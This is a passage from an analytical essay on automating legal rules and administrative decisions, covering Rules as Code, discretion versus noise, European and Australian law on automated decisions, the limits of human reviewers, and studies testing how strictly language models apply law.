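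Hildebrandt calls this freezing the future. A court hearing the first case about an electric scooter can ask whether a by-law on "vehicles" ought to cover it, but a program's list of vehicle types settles the question in advance. Programmers can add branches for new situations, but Hildebrandt expects these additions always to lag behind. She thinks open terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" suit new situations better because people can argue later about what they mean, within limits that courts set.

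Hildebrandt is right about open terms, but much of the law consists of numbers and definitions, which are rigid on paper too. One example is Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, which counts a claimant's wages in monthly periods. Some employers paid early when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, so the system counted two salaries in one month and none in the next, and the benefit varied sharply. Four working mothers took the government to court. The first judge read the regulations in a way that avoided the problem. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the wording did not allow that reading, but that the minister had been irrational not to make an exception. So the written rule was about as rigid as the software, and the women won because judges could apply an open standard, irrationality, to the minister's decision. That supports her larger point that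 people must be able to contest a rule before a court, though it also means that writing law in words doesn't by itself keep it flexible.

Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, describes code as a form of rule that can respond only to the kinds of fact its designer included. A program acts whenever its conditions hold, whatever the consequences, and does nothing when a case narrowly misses them. The rule also takes effect immediately, so nobody has a chance to read it first and decide what it requires.

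Diver takes an example from the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski, in which a library replaces its books with ebooks that delete themselves when the loan ends. A librarian might have given more time to a student who fell ill during exams, but the ebook disappears unless someone has built in a way to appeal. Borrowers could once follow the instruction to return a book by the due date, break it or ask to have it waived, whereas now it only describes what the file does.

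Diver accepts that designers can put people back into the process. A clerk who checks speed-camera photographs can cancel the fine if the vehicle is an ambulance. So a system that includes people can interpret the rule even though the program cannot. But the clerk can only correct for what she sees, and a photograph probably won't show a bleeding passenger on the back seat of a private car.

### Drafting the text and the code together

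Most of these troubles begin when programmers receive a law after the legislature has finished with it. Rules as code, a movement among officials and legislative drafters, proposes writing a machine-usable version of a rule alongside the text. In New Zealand's Better Rules project, as Diver describes it, policy officials, legal drafters, service designers and software developers worked in one team instead of handing the rule from one to the next. Developers can then question people who can still change the text. If a developer asks whether 60 consecutive readings are one breach or 60, the council can add a sentence to the by-law so that the programmer doesn't have to decide.

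Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in the movement, wants software to show drafters the logic of their own text rather than automate decisions. Drafters could then notice contradictions and broken cross-references before anyone has to litigate over them.

Special programming languages make this easier. Suppose, for example, that a short by-law has three subsections. Subsection 1 sets the speed limit on Mill Road at 50. Subsection 2 sets it at 30 between 8:00 and 9:00 on school days. Subsection 3 sets it at 80 for an ambulance answering an emergency call.

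Catala is a programming language originally designed for French tax law. The programmer copies each subsection into the file and writes its code underneath, and a lawyer checks it as they work. Subsection 1 becomes the base case, and the other two become exceptions with conditions. For an ordinary car at 8:30 on a school day, the program returns 30. For an ambulance on a call at the same time, both exceptions apply and the by-law doesn't rank them, so the program stops and reports a conflict. The drafters then have to decide which subsection prevails. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer could easily have written the exceptions one after the other, and the ambulance would have got whichever limit came first.

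Catala's compiler is designed to preserve the logic of the source code when it turns that code into a working program. No comparable method can guarantee that the source code states the law correctly, which is why a lawyer is involved.

RegelSpraak is a form of Dutch restricted enough for a computer to run. Every rule states a result followed by its conditions. In English, subsection 2 would read roughly "the speed limit of the trip is 30 km/h if the day is a school day and the time is between 8:00 and 9:00". An official who can't program can read that and object to it. But "school day" has to be a true-or-false value that somebody defines elsewhere, so a person still has to answer the question about the training day.

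Both languages come from tax, where the rules are mostly arithmetic. The Dutch tax authority uses RegelSpraak in its internal systems and on its website, partly to cope with the changes each annual budget brings. France already had a related project, M++. Grimmelmann (2022) observes in *Programming Languages and Law* that M++ programs mirror the structure of the tax law they formalise. The French tax administration has since been trying out Catala for income tax. These uses are encouraging for rules that resemble tax rules, but they are weaker evidence for areas of law that depend on words like "reasonable".

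Drafting for machines can also change what legislators are willing to enact. Diver cites a Danish policy that legislation should, where possible, use simple rules and unambiguous terms so that officials need less discretion and computers can process more cases. The Better Rules team found it hard to write machine-usable rules for a policy that nobody had designed with machines in mind. A council that wanted drivers to go at a reasonable speed past the school may settle for a limit of 30 because the software can handle it. The council at least makes that choice in public, and 30 may be the better rule, but the programmers' needs will have helped decide it.

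Diver also worries about how readable these languages are. Code that looks like a statute encourages people to treat it as one, when it is only one interpretation of the statute. He therefore argues that the coded version should never have legal force of its own. On that view, a driver whom the software charges with 60 breaches can still argue in court that, under the by-law, she committed two.

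## Deciding which judgements stay with people

A judge who decides that 60 readings amount to two breaches is interpreting the by-law. If she then cancels both fines because the driver was taking someone to hospital, she is making an exception to it. People call both acts "human judgement", along with several other things that officials do. An agency that automates its decisions can keep some of these acts and lose others, so it needs to know which ones it still has.

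### Five judgements

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to speak in general terms and that some cases fit no general statement. In those cases equity corrects the law, and the person deciding asks what the legislator would have said if he had been present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler builders used for Lesbian mouldings, because the ruler bent to the shape of the stone. Equity in this sense is narrower than doing whatever seems fair, because the judge is finishing the legislator's work rather than replacing it.

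Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring has broken the law as written, but the legislator was thinking of weapons. Recognising that a case falls outside a rule's purpose is the first of five judgements that automation can remove.

Weighing an excuse is different, because the rule may fit the case perfectly. Frank Caprio, a municipal judge in Providence, Rhode Island, heard the case of a 96-year-old man charged with speeding in a school zone. The man said he drove only when he had to and had been taking his son, who had cancer, for a blood test. Caprio dismissed the case. The limit was meant for that street, but the driver deserved little blame.

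An official can also choose leniency when there is no excuse. Police in England often offer a driver caught slightly over the speed limit a training course instead of a fine and penalty points, without requiring her to explain why she was speeding.

Officials usually decide that a case is not worth pursuing before anyone has to answer a charge. In 2008 Keir Starmer, then the chief prosecutor for England and Wales, decided not to prosecute the parents of Daniel James, a paralysed 23-year-old, for helping him travel to Switzerland to end his life. Starmer found enough evidence to prosecute them but concluded that a prosecution would not be in the public interest.

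The last judgement is whether to refuse an unlawful instruction. In 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the federal tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in his safe and did nothing with it.

Leniency and decisions not to pursue small cases can be preserved fairly well as software settings, such as a margin of 7 km/h or a minimum debt below which an agency sends no letter. The English courses already work largely by formula. Excuses can still be considered if people can appeal, but this helps only those who know they can and have the time. It is harder to make sure someone notices when a rule doesn't fit, because a person has to look at a case that the software treats as routine. The chance that someone will refuse an instruction depends on how many people it must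 pass through. Nixon's aides needed tax officials to carry out the audits, but with software that selects and starts audits, they might have needed only one person to load the list.

### The case for discretion

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, the American legal scholar Pasquale (2019) imagines a red-light camera system that takes fines straight from drivers' bank accounts, with no appeal. This "pure automation" of law keeps officials' prejudice out of the fine, but Pasquale argues that it shifts responsibility from officials to programmers whom no one holds accountable. He would require a responsible person to give reasons for a legal decision in ordinary language, so that the person affected can understand and dispute them.

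He doesn't apply this requirement everywhere. A chatbot that issues fishing licences seems sensible to him, and he notes that even enthusiasts don't want robots handing down prison sentences. The requirement has also changed since 2019, when software that could write a plausible explanation was rare. Language models now do this easily, so the requirement depends mostly on a person being responsible.

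Stated reasons may also differ from the real ones. Pasquale himself cites a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team in their state unexpectedly lost. Presumably no judge gave the loss as a reason. But an appeal court can still consider whether the stated reasons justify the sentence, whatever caused it.

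The philosopher Barry Lam makes a broader case in *Fewer Rules, Better People* (2025). According to Econlib's review, he thinks organisations drift towards detailed rules even when these don't work better. His two "laws of bureaudynamics" are that rules and their administration grow more complex over time, and that the pressure to remove discretion is much stronger than the pressure to grant it. He blames mistrust between rule makers, who expect citizens to look for loopholes, and citizens, who expect officials to abuse any freedom they have. One notorious loophole can turn a whole institution towards strict rules, but generations of bureaucratic trouble pass before anyone suggests going back.

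Lam accepts that precise rules can help people know how to comply (guidance value) and help officials determine when someone has broken the rule (process value). A rule can have one of these advantages without the other. One city bans noise more than five decibels above the surrounding level. An officer with a meter can easily apply that rule, but few residents own a meter or know that decibels are logarithmic. Machine enforcement can widen this gap, since a program can apply a rule of any complexity even when the people under it have no idea how to comply.

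His account of mistrust explains why people remove discretion, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. Residents of Ferguson had good reason to mistrust their police.

### The case against it

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also made the opposing argument that good laws should settle as much as they can and leave little to judges. His reason was that legislators have time to think, while judges decide quickly and may be moved by friendship or hatred.

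In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe another, less obvious problem, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. They call this noise, to distinguish it from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. The book also describes a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

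Noise is hard to see because each person receives only one decision. To compare it with bias, the book uses a standard equation from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right fine in a class of cases is 100. Officials set it at 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 40, so their mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 0² + 40² = 1,600. A program that always charges 130 has a mean squared error of 30² + 0² = 900. The program's error is smaller, even though every fine it sets is 30 too high.

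However, the measure ignores how the errors are distributed. A second program that charges 99 people the right amount and overcharges the hundredth, the man with the ring, by 300 also scores 900, because 300² divided by 100 is 900. The equation also assumes that somebody knows the right answer, which is easier to know for an insurance claim than for a plea of hardship.

Favouritism in leniency can sometimes be measured. Florida's speeding fines jump at 10 miles per hour over the limit, and highway patrol officers often record 9 instead as a favour to the driver. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found in "A Few Bad Apples?" (2021) that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to receive this discount, and estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. This is strong evidence against leaving this kind of leniency to officers, particularly as a published margin could give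 the same leniency to everyone.

Before it automates anything, an agency can collect similar evidence by giving the same files to several officials who don't consult each other. If their answers differ widely and they can't explain why, a firmer rule or a program could help a lot. The agency should also ask a panel with plenty of time and full information to review the results of applying the rule strictly. If the panel rejects one in a thousand and the mistakes are easy to reverse, automation with an appeal is probably fine. If it rejects one in ten, or if mistakes would take away people's home care, people should decide. A panel can share the officials' prejudices, so the agency also needs to compare how similar people from different groups fare.

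Structured judgement is an alternative to both free discretion and a program. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend this approach, in which officials score separate parts of a case before reaching an overall view. It reduces how much decisions vary and still lets someone notice the ring.

### Where the law draws the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, on two conditions. Legislation must permit automation for that kind of decision, and the official must have neither discretion about what to do nor a margin of judgement about whether the legal conditions are met.

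That approach, though it seems cautious, allows automation where Aristotle thought equity was needed, which is when a general rule leaves the official no choice. Another section partly makes up for this by requiring the authority to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic process would miss, but it doesn't give the authority power to depart from the rule. German tax law has a more practical device, a free-text field on the tax return. If a taxpayer writes in it, an official has to deal with the return.

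Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, allows an authority to automate a decision if the case needs no individual assessment or if an official has already made that assessment. The authority must write the decision rules in advance, based on the law, so it cannot use a system that has learned its own rules from data. A person must decide any request for review.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

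The word "solely" left a loophole, since a company could have a clerk approve whatever the machine produced. The Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether a decision counts as solely automated therefore depends on how much influence the machine's output has, not just on whether a person acts afterwards.

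In 2018 Australia's Full Federal Court considered whether a machine's output is a decision at all. Four years earlier, a taxpayer named Pintarich had received a computer-generated letter from the tax office giving a lump sum that would settle his debt. He borrowed money and paid it, but the office then demanded further interest and said the letter had been a mistake. The official responsible had entered details into a program but had not read the letter it produced. A majority of the court held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Nobody had gone through such a process, so there was no decision to hold the office to. Justice Kerr dissented and warned that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automation.

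The majority's view weakened human judgement in this case, although it appears to protect it, because the agency could rely on its official's inattention to avoid being bound by its own letter. Legislation can solve the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, but the legislature then has to choose which outputs. OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, now insists that the legislature make this choice. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires express legislative authority for any system that makes administrative decisions under legislation. *Automated decision making* (2025), also from OPC, adds that Senate committees will check whether a bill automates evaluative decisions, such as whether a person is fit and proper or has made reasonable efforts.

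For example, suppose an agency must pay a heating grant to everyone over 70 on a register, and may also pay a supplement in cases of hardship.

| Legal system | May software decide the basic grant? | May software decide the hardship supplement? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if legislation permits it | No |
| Finland | Yes, under rules written in advance | Only after an official has assessed the hardship |
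| GDPR | Yes, if legislation authorises it with safeguards | Yes, on the same terms |
| Australia | Yes, with express legislative authority | Yes, with express authority, but the Senate will scrutinise it |

In Germany and Finland, whether a machine may decide depends on the kind of judgement involved, while in the other two it depends mostly on whether somebody has authorised the machine. The German and Finnish approach is better at keeping hardship decisions with people, though legislators can get round it by replacing "hardship" with an income threshold.

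### Changes under discussion in late 2026

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

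A smaller change had survived in May. An explanatory passage in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Under the contract exception, a customer can currently argue that a lender doesn't need to automate her loan decision because a clerk could make it. That argument would no longer work.

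The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can't start until the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's note from November, gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing all the simplification packages. Until then, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

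Australia plans a general framework for automated decision-making but has no text yet. A royal commission recommended one in 2023 after Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government made the framework one of five priorities for AI safety. By early November it had given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Australia. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September that would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*.

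iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a government bill on disability support would instead let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. In Pintarich's case, the court found that there was no decision because no person had formed a conclusion. The bill would address this by letting the law treat the computer as having formed one.

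### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many policies divide a judgement between machines and people by having a person review the machine's output. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and blame the reviewer. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

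Some human reviewers almost never overrule the machine. When Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help, job centre clerks changed the result in 0.58 per cent of cases. The software applied a formula to a short questionnaire, so it would be surprising if clerks who met the applicants had so little to add. The low rate doesn't prove that they were careless, though, since the software could have been right in the other cases.

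A reviewer who overrules a program more often doesn't necessarily improve its results. Suppose the program gets 5 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong and the reviewer changes 10 results at random. On average she corrects 0.5 mistakes and introduces 9.5, which leaves 14 wrong. She improves on the program only if more than half of her changes are corrections.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. An agency might therefore do best to let only some of its reviewers override the machine, though it would be awkward to tell the others that they can't.

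In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that showing the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, and that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide. The trial covered one court and one simple scoring system, so it is only weak evidence about stronger algorithms.

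Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the machine at the task, and to hurt when the machine was better. So whether an agency should add a human reviewer depends on whether the person or the machine makes fewer mistakes at that task, which it can't know without testing both.

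Reviewers are also poor at catching discrimination when they see only what the machine shows them. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed discriminatory advice about as readily as fair advice.

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault once caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent difference between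 the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The workers' decisions reduced that difference to 9 per cent. Unlike the experiment's participants, the workers could read or hear what the caller had reported.

### What a reviewer needs

The first requirement is that a reviewer has information beyond the score and the data behind it. With only those, she can check the arithmetic but can't notice what is missing from the data, just as a clerk checking camera photographs can't see why a driver was in a hurry.

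A clerk who reviews a machine's decisions needs enough time to judge each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A clerk with 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which may be enough to check a number plate but not to read a medical history.

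Since November 2025, human assessors in Australia's aged-care system have visited older people and collected information, but a compulsory tool uses that information to set each person's level of funding. iTnews reports that, in many cases, people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse received a lower classification, which the assessors had no authority to override. Having just been in the person's home, the assessor is arguably in the best position to see the mistake. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill under which the tool would support the assessors' professional judgement and not replace it, but as of July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

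Formal authority to overrule a machine means little if using it damages a reviewer's career. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another American insurer, told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length its algorithm predicted, and that employees who didn't risked losing their jobs. Researchers in Poland likewise listed fear of supervisors among the reasons why clerks so rarely changed a result. An agency can reduce this pressure by asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree, because otherwise agreeing is always less work.

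Reviewers may also lose the skill they are supposed to contribute. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, an agency would need to have its reviewers decide some cases before they see the machine's answer.

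## Testing whether a language model can make those judgements

All of these arrangements assume that a person has to supply the judgement. That was true of older enforcement software, which could only check the conditions its programmers had written. A language model can process an ordinary letter from the driver, and an agency can instruct it to consider why the council set the limit, whether the driver had an excuse and whether a warning would be enough.

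How strictly a machine applies a rule therefore becomes a design choice. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to build legal rules and methods into AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) say that a designer must decide, among other things, whether the system interprets a rule by its text or by the purpose behind it. They add that AI systems can't yet reason well enough about principles such as fairness for interpretation by purpose to work.

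A model still can't weigh facts that never reach it, and somebody has to check with the hospital whether the driver's story is true.

### Judges, students and GPT on the same cases

The best-known experiments are by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or didn't. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions. A defendant's likeability doesn't affect guilt in law, so someone who simply followed the law would respond only to the precedent.

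Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, while precedent had no clear effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as did law students who took part in the same experiment. Tech.co's *Study*, a news report, says GPT-4o followed the law in over 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent. It also says that sympathy swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time, but the experiment can't show that, because each judge saw only one version of the defendant. The experiment can only compare groups of about eight judges each. The finding about precedent is stronger than these small groups suggest, because a later experiment with 299 judges in seven countries could barely detect an effect of precedent either.

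Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, with little success. Other researchers compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Designers could therefore choose how strict these models were, but mostly at one extreme or the other, and an agency that wants to apply a rule with occasional exceptions needs something in between.

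Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (February 2026), used a case about a road accident. In Lawtee's summary (*Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*), someone offers a friend a ride and the friend is hurt in a crash. The court had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota has a standard that they apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute.

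GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges whom Daniel Klerman and Spamann had tested on the same materials did so about half the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

### Whether departing from the law is judgement or error

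With two states to choose from, a judge who tossed a coin or always picked the law more generous to the injured passenger would also be right half the time. Posner nevertheless suggested in an April 2026 lecture that the machine's consistency may be a weakness. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students are just as rigid and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without the experience and institutional pressures that shape real decisions.

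The comparison with students shows that rigidity goes with inexperience, but not that the experienced judges had good reasons for departing from the law. In the war crimes case they probably didn't, because a pleasant manner doesn't excuse the defendant's conduct or take it outside the purpose of the law. Spamann and Klöhn also found that the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character, so nobody could have challenged its influence on appeal. The judges' departure from the law looks much more like bias than like Aristotle's equity.

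The road accident case is less clear. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the standard allows. Two careful judges in South Dakota could disagree about which state had the closer connection, but judges in Wyoming could hardly disagree about where the car crashed, so departures there are much harder to defend as judgement.

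The main gap in both experiments, for machine enforcement, is that neither included a fact that might have justified an exception to the rule. The models responded to precedent and the place of the accident, which were legally relevant, and mostly ignored sympathy, which was not. A speed camera also responds to speed and ignores sympathy for the driver. A test of whether a model can recognise an exception would need to include a case like that of the man with the iron ring.

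### The same question in other words

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered installing a trampoline. He reasoned that a model trained on so much text could help show how people normally use a word. But if the answer depends on how the judge phrases the question, it is poor evidence of ordinary meaning.

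Jonathan Choi tested this in "Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges" (2025). He took five disputes from an article that had recommended using models to help with interpretation, and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. The answers varied considerably with the phrasing, and this held for several models and several ways of extracting a yes or no from their output.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each with nine versions of the question. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, another asked whether he was not covered, and others reversed the order of the options. The models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

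That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered, would confuse a person too. GPT-4, released in 2023, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were small, and several had been trained only to predict text. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

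Even GPT-4 made odd mistakes. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage caused by a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her claim, but only 17 per cent of the people who judged the case thought she was covered.

Unstable answers are also easy to exploit. An insurer can try different wordings until one supports its refusal, and a judge can do the same without quite meaning to. This undermines the claim that models make interpretation more objective by leaving judges fewer choices. Pruss and Allen reject that claim in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

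The choice of model can matter even more. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading models advised on 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract for a better offer and fully compensate the other party. Under the basic set-up, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. An agency could therefore get opposite policies from two suppliers, even if each supplier's model was almost perfectly consistent.

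GPT-5's perfect score on the road accident doesn't contradict these findings. That experiment mainly varied the facts, and the law had a definite answer in each version, whereas Choi and Purushothama's group varied the phrasing of questions about vague words. Models may well be more consistent where the law is clear, but these experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from GPT-5 being a newer model.

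Some evidence also favours the models. Interpretation is usually hard to score because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) avoids this problem by testing predictions against terms that the parties to a contract actually wrote, and finds that interpreters can recover those terms from the surrounding text. But what the parties would have written is a question of fact. The same method can't test a judgement about whether a town should forgive a frightened driver, because that isn't a question of fact and there is no written answer to check against.

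### Facts, violations and leniency

Agencies can also make a model too harsh through the examples they train it on. Aparna Balagopalan, David Madras and colleagues showed how in "Judging Facts, Judging Norms" (2023). They asked some people whether photographs showed an aggressive-looking dog. They gave others a housing rule against aggressive dogs and asked whether each dog broke it. People were more likely to say that a dog looked aggressive than that it broke the rule. The researchers found similar gaps for clothing, school meals and online comments, and the average difference ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points. Models trained on the factual answers then found more violations than people did when given the rule.

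This is probably because people become more careful when they know an answer will count against someone. Asking them the factual question removed that care before any training began.

These were classifiers, each trained for a single rule. An agency is now more likely to give a general model the rule and the case file, which avoids this particular problem. The problem could return if the agency only asks the model to check which facts are present and has a fixed program set fines from its answers.

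### Models released in 2026

The most direct recent test starts from lawyers' judgements instead of factual labels. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each one, lawyers and law professors wrote up the judgment the court gave, a rigid judgment that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and an ungrounded one that argued from the story without proper legal support. The researchers then checked which of the three a model's outcome and sentence came closest to. The results for the 128 cases in the final test were:

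| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the commercial models (the top four) tend to fail by being rigid and the open-weight ones (the bottom three) by being ungrounded. This is true of the proportions of each model's mistakes, although for Gemini the difference is too small to mean much. But every open-weight model made at least as many rigid mistakes as every commercial one. The stronger models seem to have mostly stopped inventing legal grounds, so rigid mistakes make up a larger share of a much smaller total.

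The scores may also overstate the models' ability. GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 85 per cent of cases, although human judges given identical files often differ by years. The researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, but the cases had public recordings, so the models may have been trained on reports of them. The precedents supplied with each case may have helped the models match the court's sentences too. The benchmark also treats the court's decision as correct, so a model would lose marks for showing justified mercy where the court had shown none.

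The study supports the idea that strictness depends on design. On its own, Qwen3.8-27B gave 19 rigid and 39 ungrounded results. When the researchers ran the same model inside a system that searches legal materials, it gave 23 rigid and 2 ungrounded. Their own system, which establishes the facts separately and then supplies lessons about how courts have treated similar circumstances, gave 12 rigid and 7 ungrounded. Without those lessons, its mistakes shifted back towards rigid ones.

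In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about standards, such as how long a police traffic stop should take, to 26 models from six developers and to 500 people. About half of the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but were more alike, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed number. The study also found, tentatively, that the models' answers were more favourable to governments and companies, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. The questions gave almost no context and the models had to answer without showing any reasoning, so the study measures their first guess more than their ability to weigh a case.

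Uniform answers are a bigger problem when the officials themselves disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. Everyone agreed where the regulations prescribed how to mark, but where they didn't, two examiners read them one way and the third another, and both readings made sense. Twenty-two models graded at or near the majority reading. Only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came near the minority reading, and not consistently. An agency that replaced three examiners with three models would probably never find out that there was a second reading.

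*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that the word has one correct meaning. Critics have mostly questioned whether models can find that meaning, and much less often whether it exists.

Some ways of scoring models make the same assumption. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. That is an advantage if the differences between judges are noise. But a model can score well on this measure just by giving the typical sentence, and a judge who noticed something the others missed would score badly.

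### A test to run before deployment

A council that wants a model to decide appeals against speeding fines can test it on matched cases. It takes, say, 100 past appeals and writes two altered copies of each, one changing a fact that should not matter, such as the driver's nationality, and the other changing a fact that should, such as whether the driver was speeding because a passenger was bleeding or because the passenger was late for a film. Somebody with legal authority has to decide beforehand which facts should matter. That also lets the council find out before the test if its lawyers disagree about whether a fact such as remorse is relevant.

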